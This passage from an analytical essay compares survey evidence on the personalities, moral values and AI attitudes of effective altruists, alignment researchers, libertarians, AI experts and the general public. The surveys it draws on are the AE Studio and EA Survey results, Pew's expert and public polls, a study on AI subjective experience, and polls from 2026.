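Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored higher than the general population on openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions). Only the effective altruists scored higher on agreeableness. The population figures came from the study that validated the questionnaire, so some of these gaps may reflect differences in the makeup of the samples. The extraversion result surprised people who knew the communities, and it may mostly reflect who responds to a request on a forum. The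 differences between the two groups were modest. The published test statistics imply that effective altruists were about 0.3 standard deviations more agreeable and more conscientious than alignment researchers.

The moral questionnaire had three scales: traditionalism (loyalty, authority and custom), compassion (fairness and care for the vulnerable), and liberty (freedom from government control and the right to personal wealth). Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion and lower on liberty. These scores fit their politics, since about 80% of effective altruists and 55% of alignment researchers called themselves progressive. The two samples combined included six conservatives.

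AE Studio did not report the public's scores on the moral scales. Its respondents scored low on traditionalism because they disagreed with traditionalist statements, but a random sample of Americans might have disagreed with some of them too. The low scores are consistent with the large religious gap between Astral Codex Ten readers and the public, so a real difference in traditionalism is likely, though its size is unknown.

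In the alignment survey, more than 60% of the researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI development. When Berg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each person's answer from personality and moral scores, the liberty score was the most useful predictor. That makes sense, since a pause would probably require governments to restrict companies. But a model that uses many scores from 125 people can easily pick up chance patterns. The question also combined two proposals, and some people might want slower development but not a complete halt.

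Support for a pause or slowdown depends on who counts as a researcher. One reader of the results calculated that about 55% of respondents who had published alignment papers supported one, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. This reader had taken the survey mainly to earn a donation for AI Safety Camp, a training programme short of money, and doubted that they belonged in the sample because they were so new to the field. Only seven of the 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, too few to have produced the overall result on their own.

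### A dispute over who is typical

AE Studio's most contested finding was that engaged effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. They gave AI risk an average of 3.84 out of 5, but predicted that the community would give it 4.43. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were "lukewarm" about longtermism.

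The EA Survey disputed this because its own, much larger samples showed the opposite among committed members. AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest both among more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations and among about 800 who worked directly on a cause. The survey interpreted the movement as split rather than lukewarm, with one camp favouring longtermist causes and another favouring helping people and animals now.

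AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different things. Its respondents could call every cause promising, whereas the EA Survey asked about resources, which makes people choose between causes. The EA Survey accepted that this could explain some of the difference, but said it made AE Studio's question a poor measure of priorities. "Promising" can suggest a young field with room to grow. Someone might also want most of the money to go to AI without wanting the movement to have a "primary focus".

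A simpler explanation is that AE Studio sent technical alignment researchers to a separate questionnaire, which removed many of the people most likely to put AI first from the effective altruist sample. If these researchers made up a fifth of engaged members and all rated AI risk 5 out of 5 (both figures are hypothetical), including them would raise the average AI risk rating from 3.84 to about 4.07. That would close more than a third of the gap between what respondents thought and what they expected others to think.

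The EA Survey is therefore the better guide to the movement's priorities, and AE Studio said it would give the larger survey more weight when deciding what to do. AE Studio also changed its headline to say that effective altruists were not "collectively aligned" on longtermism, a claim both datasets support. Both sides agreed that a sizeable minority thinks the movement has moved too far towards AI.

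### Readers, members and leaders

Even a perfect survey of these communities would mostly describe people who will never run an AI company. The members outsiders notice, such as the most active commenters, may not be typical either. Scott Alexander had the impression from comments on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that readers wanted the harshest possible punishment for crime. But the blog reports that in its survey, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times.

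There is a little evidence on how the movement's leaders differ from its members. *EA Survey*, a report on an earlier wave, compares members' ideal division of resources with one from the 2019 Leaders' Forum, a gathering of prominent effective altruists. Members would give 30% to global health, 19% to farm animals and 39% to AI and other existential risks. The leaders would give less to the first two and more to the third. Members as a whole had moved towards AI after 2019, so a comparison from the same year would probably have shown a larger gap. Highly engaged members gave similar answers to members overall, which suggests that commitment alone does not explain how leaders differ.

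Leaders may differ in temperament too. About 18% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed (some 22 people) led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and a number of them were extremely optimistic. The survey measured optimism as a general trait, with items such as seeing the glass as half full, and not as a forecast about AI. Most of these leaders probably ran small non-profits. Founders of large AI companies have also been selected for ambition and risk tolerance, among other things, while fewer than 15% of AE Studio's respondents in either community said they were strongly inclined to take risks.

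## How common effective altruist moral views are in the wider population

Surveys of effective altruists cover people who have already joined the movement, so they can't show whether everyone else would reject the same ideas or has just never come across them. *The psychology of (in)effective altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) gives two kinds of reason why most donors neglect the charities that do the most good. One is motivation, such as treating a donation as a matter of personal preference, and the other is lack of knowledge, such as not realising how much charities differ in effectiveness. If the main obstacle is motivation, effective altruist views will probably remain uncommon, but many more people might accept them after hearing the arguments if it is lack of knowledge.

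### Wide concern and a focus on effectiveness

Caviola also helped develop two short questionnaires that measure how well a person's moral attitudes fit effective altruism. One measures expansive altruism, the willingness to spend time or money on helping others, even those who are far away and stir no strong feelings. Its items include whether people would make significant sacrifices for strangers they will never meet, and whether suffering matters about equally in every species. The other measures effectiveness-focus, the willingness to choose whatever helps most even when this feels wrong. One of its statements is that people should usually help a larger group over a smaller one, even if that seems unfair. Another is that it is wrong to do some good when an alternative would do much more.

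Each questionnaire has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers gave the questionnaires to Americans recruited online, to New York University (NYU) students, most of whom studied business or economics, and to 226 effective altruists recruited through social media.

| | Americans online | NYU students | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
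| Average expansive altruism | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Average effectiveness-focus | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Averaged 4 or more on both | 49% | 39% | 95% |
| Averaged 5 or more on both | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| Averaged 6 or more on both | 3% | 2% | 33% |

Based on the averages, effective altruists scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the online sample on expansive altruism and about 1.6 higher on effectiveness-focus. These gaps are much larger than most gaps between social groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen effective altruist would be more focused on effectiveness than a randomly chosen American about 87% of the time.

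Neither expansive altruism nor effectiveness-focus is rare among the public, but having both is unusual because the two traits are only weakly correlated (0.23). Women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism and men on effectiveness-focus. Men made up 54% of the online sample but 73% of those who averaged 5 or more on both traits. Americans with more education or income scored slightly lower on expansive altruism, so these factors don't explain why effective altruists score so high on it.

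The 14% figure probably overestimates how many people could become committed effective altruists. All the statements are worded positively, so people who agree with almost anything will score high, and saying you would change careers is easier than doing it. One of the developers thought that even 6% was probably an overestimate. In an informal repeat with 27 Stanford first-year students taking a course on preventing human extinction, only one averaged 5 or more on both.

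The questionnaires may also exaggerate the gap between effective altruists and the public. When designing them, the researchers kept only statements that predicted agreement with effective altruism or interest in it, so their answers were bound to separate members from outsiders.

People can be very generous without sharing the effective altruist outlook. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%. Organ donors scored higher than the public on expansive altruism but lower on effectiveness-focus. Yet when dividing money between more and less effective causes, they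 chose the more effective ones more often than the public did. Many people may therefore act on effectiveness in a particular case without accepting it as a principle.

### Impartial concern and harm for the greater good

Effective altruism is closely linked to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways, which their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures separately.

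Five statements measure impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone's welfare even when it requires great personal sacrifice. One says that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and another that they should not favour those close to them. Four others measure acceptance of instrumental harm, which means harming some people as a means of helping more people. One of these says that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

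Kahane and colleagues tested the scale on two online samples of 960 and 282 people. On the same scale from 1 to 7, the averages were about 3.7 for impartial beneficence and 3.3 for instrumental harm, so respondents leaned toward disagreement on both. In each sample, 16% averaged 5 or more on impartial beneficence. The shares were 9% and 5% for instrumental harm, and 5% and 4% for the whole scale. The public looks less altruistic here than on the expansive altruism questionnaire, probably because this scale includes sacrifices as large as giving up a kidney. Estimates of how many people share effective altruist values depend heavily on how demanding the statements are.

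Among the public, the two parts of the scale, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, are barely correlated (0.04 and 0.14). People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Among 81 moral philosophers, just over half of them graduate students, the correlation was 0.75. This doesn't prove that studying philosophy links the two attitudes, because the researchers deliberately recruited from both utilitarian-leaning groups, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, and anti-utilitarian ones, which tends to raise the correlation. Scores also had no clear relationship with years spent in the field.

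Effective altruists score unusually high on both parts of the scale. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave it to the same effective altruists, organ donors and members of the public. Effective altruists and organ donors both scored above the public on impartial beneficence, and effective altruists scored highest. Effective altruists also accepted instrumental harm more than either of the other groups. They put less weight on family loyalty, deference to authority and returning favours. Since the public sample had similar demographics, age and education are unlikely to explain these differences.

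Greater acceptance of instrumental harm matters if some of these people gain power over others. One of the four statements endorses temporary political oppression if nothing else can secure people's well-being. However, agreement with that statement correlated least with the rest of the subscale, so a high subscale score is weak evidence that someone would approve of oppression. The statements also assume that the harm will achieve its aim, so a person might accept all four and still think that it almost never does in practice.

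### Self-described libertarians

Libertarianism, another minority outlook that people often associate with technology, starts from individual liberty instead of everyone's welfare. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) compared 11,994 Americans who called themselves libertarians on a research website between 2007 and 2011 with liberals and conservatives who used the same site. The table gives standardized gaps, where a positive number means libertarians scored higher.

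| Measure | Compared with liberals | Compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberty | 2.56 | 0.52 |
| Liberty in private life | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Moral concern about harm | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Moral concern about authority | 0.06 | −1.42 |
| Self-direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Universalism | −1.06 | 0.12 |
| Benevolence | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Power | 0.06 | −0.34 |
| Identification with people everywhere | −0.84 | 0.06 |

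Libertarians cared more about liberty than liberals or conservatives did, and less about most other moral concerns. They gave little weight to authority, as liberals did, and cared less than liberals about the welfare of people everywhere, as conservatives did. They did not value power unusually highly. About 80% of the libertarians were men, but most of the gaps were almost as large when the researchers compared only the men in each group.

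The sample is self-selected, and Iyer and colleagues do not claim that it represents libertarians in general. Whether people call themselves libertarians is also an imperfect guide to their values. When the researchers grouped about 3,100 people by their moral scores alone, one group of 354 strongly supported both kinds of liberty and showed little concern for anything else. About 60% of this group called themselves libertarians, but the published percentages imply that it included only about half of the libertarians in the analysis.

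Technology circles as a whole fit the libertarian profile poorly. Most of the founders surveyed in 2017 rejected a statement of libertarian principles, and they supported redistribution. Founders share libertarians' low regard for authority, but liberals do too, so this doesn't show that founders are libertarian. European technology workers score above the public on universalism, the Schwartz value on which libertarians fall furthest below liberals. Effective altruists fit the libertarian profile even less, because concern for distant strangers is central to their outlook.

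Some founders who favour light regulation and oppose redistribution may value liberty in its own right. So may some of the rationalists who call themselves libertarians, though others may want small government because they think it makes people better off. Iyer and colleagues did not study technology workers separately, so their results don't show how many of them value liberty in its own right.

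### Human extinction and future people

Views on human extinction are a useful test of how far the public shares longtermist values. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only extinction also destroys humanity's entire future.

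*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people find human extinction "uniquely bad". Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The study counted people who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction uniquely bad.

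The researchers varied the wording to find out why people answered as they did. To draw attention away from immediate deaths, they replaced humans with zebras in one version and had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them in another. In a third version, they reminded people to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last, they said that survivors would recover and that humanity would then enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

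| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The researchers recruited the people in the last column through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk. Only 65 of them answered the second question, but their answers to the plain question differed from the public's by more than chance can explain.

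All the changes of wording moved answers towards the longtermist view, although the small effect of the sterility version among Americans could be due to chance. The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Including them in the British sample would lower the figure for the plain question from 23% to 19% and the figure for the very good future from 77% to 67%, but the effect would still be very large.

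The reminder shows that many people hadn't been thinking about the distant future. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still gave the original answer after reading it, and some of those who didn't may have been following what sounded like a hint. Telling participants that the future would be very good had a much larger effect, but it did this by changing the facts they were asked to judge. People who expect the future to be short or miserable can share a longtermist's values and still not think extinction uniquely bad.

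It is also unclear from the experiment exactly what people would regret losing, because the version with the very good future mentioned the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture. In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to neutral, whereas many longtermist arguments depend on a firm yes. Some people who find extinction uniquely bad may therefore be thinking of the end of civilisation rather than the loss of future happy lives.

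### Minority taste or unfamiliar argument

People can think human extinction would be bad without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. Of 185 Americans asked whether reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, 63% agreed. But when another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so some people probably put it near the top and others near the bottom.

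Low estimates of the risk of human extinction don't fully explain why many people don't make preventing it the top priority. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. The median Chinese participant put it at 15% and set the threshold at 40%. In one of two experiments meant to change Americans' priorities, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. This made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see, and lowered the median chance of extinction that people required from 20% to 9.5%. But their priorities barely changed when they then chose between extinction risk and current problems.

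The other experiment tested more directly whether hearing the argument is enough to persuade people. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be, which is the reasoning behind many longtermist conclusions. Most could apply the method in practice questions, but the trained group's priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's, and the trained group gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction.

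Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current problem) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction risk), the untreated groups averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. This difference is far larger than the effect of either intervention. It may have arisen because people answered different questions beforehand. If so, their priorities are easy to change, though not necessarily by argument.

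Other evidence suggests that people agree with effective altruism more readily than they commit to it. After reading a short summary of effective altruism, 259 Americans rated their agreement at 4.8 out of 7 on average. About 45% would consider giving away a tenth of their income, but only 24% wanted to sign up for a newsletter. *Responsibility to future generations* describes an experiment in which a text about longtermism made people feel more responsible for future generations and more supportive of climate policy. The effects were mostly small, and the text did not increase donations.

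People who know the arguments for effective altruist moral views well often reject them. Of the 77 moral philosophers who told Kahane and colleagues which ethical view was closest to their own, only 19 chose a form of utilitarianism, even though the sample included people from effective altruist organisations. Effective altruists need not be utilitarians, but these philosophers had certainly heard the case for impartial concern. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) doubt that longtermism can become a permanent part of human values while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

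The evidence therefore favours the "minority taste" reading for the demanding parts of the outlook, such as treating strangers like family or prioritising preventing extinction over reducing poverty. The "unfamiliar argument" reading is better supported for the narrower claim that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe humanity could survive, since most people accept this once they assume a very good future. The potential audience is much larger than the existing movement, even if it is nearer 6% of the public than 14%. Fifteen minutes of training is a weak test of what months of reading and discussion might do, and nobody appears to have followed a random sample of people through anything longer.

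## AI researchers and the public asked the same questions about AI

Comparisons between technologists and the public often rely on answers to different questions, but several research teams have asked AI researchers and members of the public the same questions at about the same time. These surveys allow the cleanest comparisons available, although most of their questions are about AI and few are about values in general. Differences in the answers may reflect different values, but they may also reflect different forecasts, knowledge of the technology or financial stakes in it.

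### How Pew found its experts

The largest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, collected between August and October 2024. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits mainly from randomly chosen home addresses. The response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later left, but Pew can weight the adults' answers to match official figures on age, education and other traits.

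There are no official figures on AI experts and no list of them, so the survey team collected the names of people who had presented or published at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to business fairs and meetings on ethics and law. After removing people who lived abroad, the team found email addresses for 7,933 of the remaining 8,377. About 12% of the people on the list answered.

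Of these experts, 74% were men, 40% were students, 66% worked at a university and 21% worked at a private company. Brian Kennedy, one of the researchers, explains in Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that the results describe only the experts who replied. But non-response is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Of the experts who replied, 56% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 17% of the public. For the full list of experts to match the public's 17%, only about 12% of those who didn't reply could have expected the same.

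### Who expects to benefit

The figures below are percentages. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| View | AI experts | American public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| AI will be bad for the United States over the next 20 years | 15 | 35 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
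| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

The gap in optimism about the country is very large. If optimism follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, 56% and 17% imply a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly twice the gap between technology founders and ordinary Democrats on social issues.

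Much of this gap is a difference in forecasts. For example, 74% of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. But whether someone calls an effect "good" also depends on their values.

The question about personal benefit is different because both groups could be right. It is reasonable for an AI researcher to expect more work and higher pay, and for a cashier to expect to lose their job. Among both AI researchers and the public, 73% expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers. The two groups could therefore differ widely in how much they expect to benefit personally, even if everyone agreed about what AI will do and wanted the same things for society.

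Knowledge of AI may also explain part of the difference. Almost all the experts had used a chatbot by 2024, compared with a third of the public. They were still more pessimistic than the public about some effects of AI. More of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), which they would have had little reason to say if they only wanted to defend their industry.

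Worry about job losses is more likely to involve values, because it depends on both how likely someone thinks a loss is and how much they mind it. If everyone who was highly concerned about job losses also expected fewer jobs, then among those who expected fewer jobs, 88% of the public and 64% of the experts were highly concerned. This is only suggestive, because the published figures don't show how the same people answered both questions. Experts might care less about the people who lose their jobs, but they might also expect the losses to be small or feel safe in their own jobs.

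Experts and the public differed much less in their concern about inaccurate information and bias. If experts were less worried because they liked AI in general, they would presumably be less worried about these problems too. Their lower concern seems specific to work and relationships, which may be where their own lives differ most from other people's.

About half of the experts thought they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them, compared with 13% of the public. Another 63% of the public said they never would, either because they want to run their own lives or because they expect AI to remain unreliable.

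### Control and regulation

McClain and colleagues found that 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Another 38% of the experts were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 19% of the public. The public was also more often unsure (26%, compared with 4% of the experts). Among people who gave a definite answer, the desire for more control was more common in the public (74%) than among the experts (60%).

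Experts and the public had similar views on regulation, even when unsure respondents are excluded. About six in ten members of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. Without the unsure, both figures rise to about 70%. Most in both groups also had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly (55% of experts and 59% of the public).

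The two groups might still want very different laws, because answering "not far enough" depends on both what a person wants and what they expect the government to do. Someone who wants modest safety tests and expects no law would give the same answer as someone who wants a ban and expects only modest safety tests.

### Men, women and employers

The experts disagreed among themselves, particularly by sex. The table gives percentages.

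| View | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States | 63 | 36 |
| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81 | 64 |
| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58 | 30 |
| Want more control over AI in their lives | 54 | 67 |
| AI designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well | 50 | 27 |

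Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women thought AI would be good for the country. McClain and colleagues report a wider gap between men and women among experts, and in percentage points it is almost three times as wide. Some of this comes from the cutoff, because few members of the public of either sex were optimistic. On the bell-curve assumption, the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations among experts and 0.4 among the public, so it is still wider among experts, but by much less.

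Female experts were still three times as likely as women in general to be optimistic, so the large share of men among the experts can explain only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. Knowledge alone doesn't easily explain why male and female experts disagree, since both work on AI. Women may expect to benefit less from AI, which would fit their doubts about whether its designers consider women's views. Male and female experts may also work on different subjects. The conferences covered both engineering and ethics, and someone who studies biased algorithms has reasons for concern largely unrelated to their sex.

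Experts at companies and universities differed most on whether they trusted companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. Financial interest may explain this difference, but company experts may also know about safety work that outsiders can't see, and people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. The two groups differed less on whether AI would be good for the country, with 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts saying it would. Working in industry therefore can't explain most of the gap between experts and the public.

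### AI that might have feelings

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about both forecasts and values in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, so they come closer to separating the two. In their definition, a being has subjective experience if it can take in the world from one viewpoint of its own, for example by seeing, hearing or feeling pleasure or pain. Under many ethical theories, any being with this ability matters morally, so deciding whether to build such an AI is partly a moral choice.

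In May 2024 the study surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading machine learning conferences or journals in 2022. It also surveyed 825 American adults, chosen through the online platform Prolific to match the country on sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Only 6.2% of the invited AI researchers took part. However, the invitation described the survey only as related to AI, so a special interest in machine consciousness probably didn't determine who replied.

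The two groups made similar forecasts. The median respondent in each gave a 50% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050. The median AI researcher put the chance that one already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public at 5%. However, the public thought it more likely that no such AI would ever exist, with a median estimate of 25%, compared with the researchers' 10%.

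They disagreed much more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build such systems and 31% disagreed. Among the AI researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), 352 members of the public averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 1.39, and 243 researchers averaged −0.70 with a standard deviation of 1.20. The groups differ in size, so the pooled standard deviation gives more weight to the larger one:

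pooled standard deviation = √[(351 × 1.39² + 242 × 1.20²) / 593] ≈ 1.32

d = (0.20 − (−0.70)) / 1.32 ≈ 0.68

Excluding people who answered "I don't know", the two groups' answers overlap by 71%. Two bell curves this far apart would overlap by about 73%, though answers on a five-point scale don't form bell curves. The average difference is fairly large, but many AI researchers gave the same answers to this question as many members of the public.

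The same calculation for other questions helps show where the disagreement comes from. A positive d means the public scored higher. The averages use the same scale from −2 to 2, except in the two rows given as percentages. "Such AI" means AI with subjective experience.

| Question | Public | AI researchers | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI will exist by 2100 | 58% | 61% | −0.10 |
| Confidence that an AI has experiences needed to give it some moral consideration | 62% | 60% | 0.06 |
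| Society should protect the welfare of such AI for its own sake | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Society should protect animals' welfare for their own sake | 1.61 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| Such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Governments should ban such AI | −0.13 | −0.91 | 0.60 |
| Governments should regulate such AI now | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| Developers should never build such AI | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.68 |

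The groups barely differed in when they expected such AI or in how much they thought its welfare mattered, so neither can explain much of the gap of 0.6 to 0.7 on policy. Expected danger explains more. But even if people's views on danger perfectly predicted whether they opposed building such AI, the danger gap of 0.39 would account for little more than half of the 0.68 gap in opposition. With a more realistic correlation of 0.5 (an assumed figure), it would account for about 0.2. A single question about danger is a noisy measure, so the true contribution may be larger.

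Something else must explain the rest. AI researchers have an interest in avoiding rules that would restrict their work. They may also care more than the public about scientific freedom, or be more willing to take risks for discovery, and either would be a difference in values or predispositions. General hostility to regulation doesn't explain it, because 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such AI, compared with 70% of the public. The researchers mainly objected to a ban and were divided over whether to regulate now.

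Differences in knowledge, or at least in assumptions, also affect what people think a ban would prevent. Most of the public believed an AI would need subjective experience to work as well as a skilled human therapist (68%) or a fair judge (61%), compared with 43% and 33% of the AI researchers. People who hold this belief might expect a ban to rule out AI therapists and judges. Still, the public supported a ban more than the researchers did, perhaps because many people don't want AI in those jobs.

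The survey also provides rare evidence about AI researchers' religious and political views. On a seven-point scale of religiosity, 61% of the researchers chose the lowest point, compared with 33% of the public, and the full distributions imply a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. About 70% of the researchers placed themselves left of centre politically, compared with 44% of the public. But only 13% of the researchers chose the two most left-wing points on the eleven-point scale, compared with 20% of the public, which means many of the researchers were moderately left-wing. Fewer than half of the researchers lived in North America, while everyone in the public sample did, so differences between countries may explain part of the religious gap.

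### Consent for training data

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and companies with 212 members of the public. It found that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without explicit consent. Most people in both groups were opposed (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public). The difference may partly reflect financial interest, since companies want to use other people's work.

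Loakman and Lin discuss these answers as views on copyrighted work, but the question was about "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos. Much of that material is under copyright, but some respondents may have been thinking about the privacy of their own posts rather than copyright.

The 27-point gap in this sample describes only part of the difference between the two groups. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen practitioner would be more permissive than a randomly chosen member of the public about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. That figure is modest because so many people in both groups were opposed.

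Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, recruited in 2025 through university email lists, Reddit, industry contacts and a site where people exchange survey responses. Most participants lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The practitioners were much gloomier about AI than Pew's experts. Only 33% took a favourable view of its long-term effect on society, and 46% considered its present effect negative. The 31% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for AI practitioners in general, although practitioners were more favourable to AI than the public in both surveys.

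Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it slow and expensive to get permission to train on people's work, and may earn more if their products succeed. Members of the public may see companies profiting from work they didn't pay for. Forecasts could also matter, since someone who expects companies in countries with looser laws to pull ahead has a reason to accept training without consent.

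Technology workers outside AI didn't differ significantly from the rest of the public. If general enthusiasm for technology explained the AI practitioners' answers, these workers should have been more permissive too. The practitioners' direct stake in AI, or knowledge that only they have, would explain the result better. This is weak evidence, though, because the comparison involved only about 64 technology workers.

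In an earlier study, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) asked about values more directly. They asked 175 AI practitioners and 743 people chosen to represent the American population how important they found values such as fairness, privacy, safety and performance in AI systems. The practitioners rated such values as less important overall than the public did, and prioritized different ones. These ratings are better evidence of a difference in values than forecasts of AI's effects are, but they still concern what people want from a product. A practitioner who gives privacy a lower rating may care less about it, or may think existing systems already protect it well enough.

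### Public opinion in 2026

AI has changed a great deal since the paired surveys of 2024 and 2025, but Americans' overall feelings about it have changed less. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. But concern among adults under 30 has kept rising and reached 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

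Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives nearly the same share for February, 63%, with 19% satisfied with the pace and 16% unsure.

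The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found stronger support for intervention. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. These are policy attitudes, and fear explains at least some of them, since 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

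AP-NORC's questions about the government's priorities come closer to measuring values. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call everything important, so the difference between 80% and 50% is more informative than either figure alone. Someone who sees innovation only as a way to improve people's lives might still rate it as less important than those lives.

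These polls count against the idea that greater familiarity will soon close the gap between the public and experts. The Quinnipiac University Poll had reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. That doesn't prove that using AI makes people more negative, because the new users and the new critics may be different people. But if lack of experience were the main reason for the public's pessimism, wider use should have begun to reduce it.

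Nobody appears to have repeated the expert surveys in 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, compares experts with the public using figures from Pew's 2024 surveys, such as the 84% of experts and 44% of the public who expected AI to improve medical care. Because the respondents are the same, this comparison doesn't independently confirm Pew's findings.

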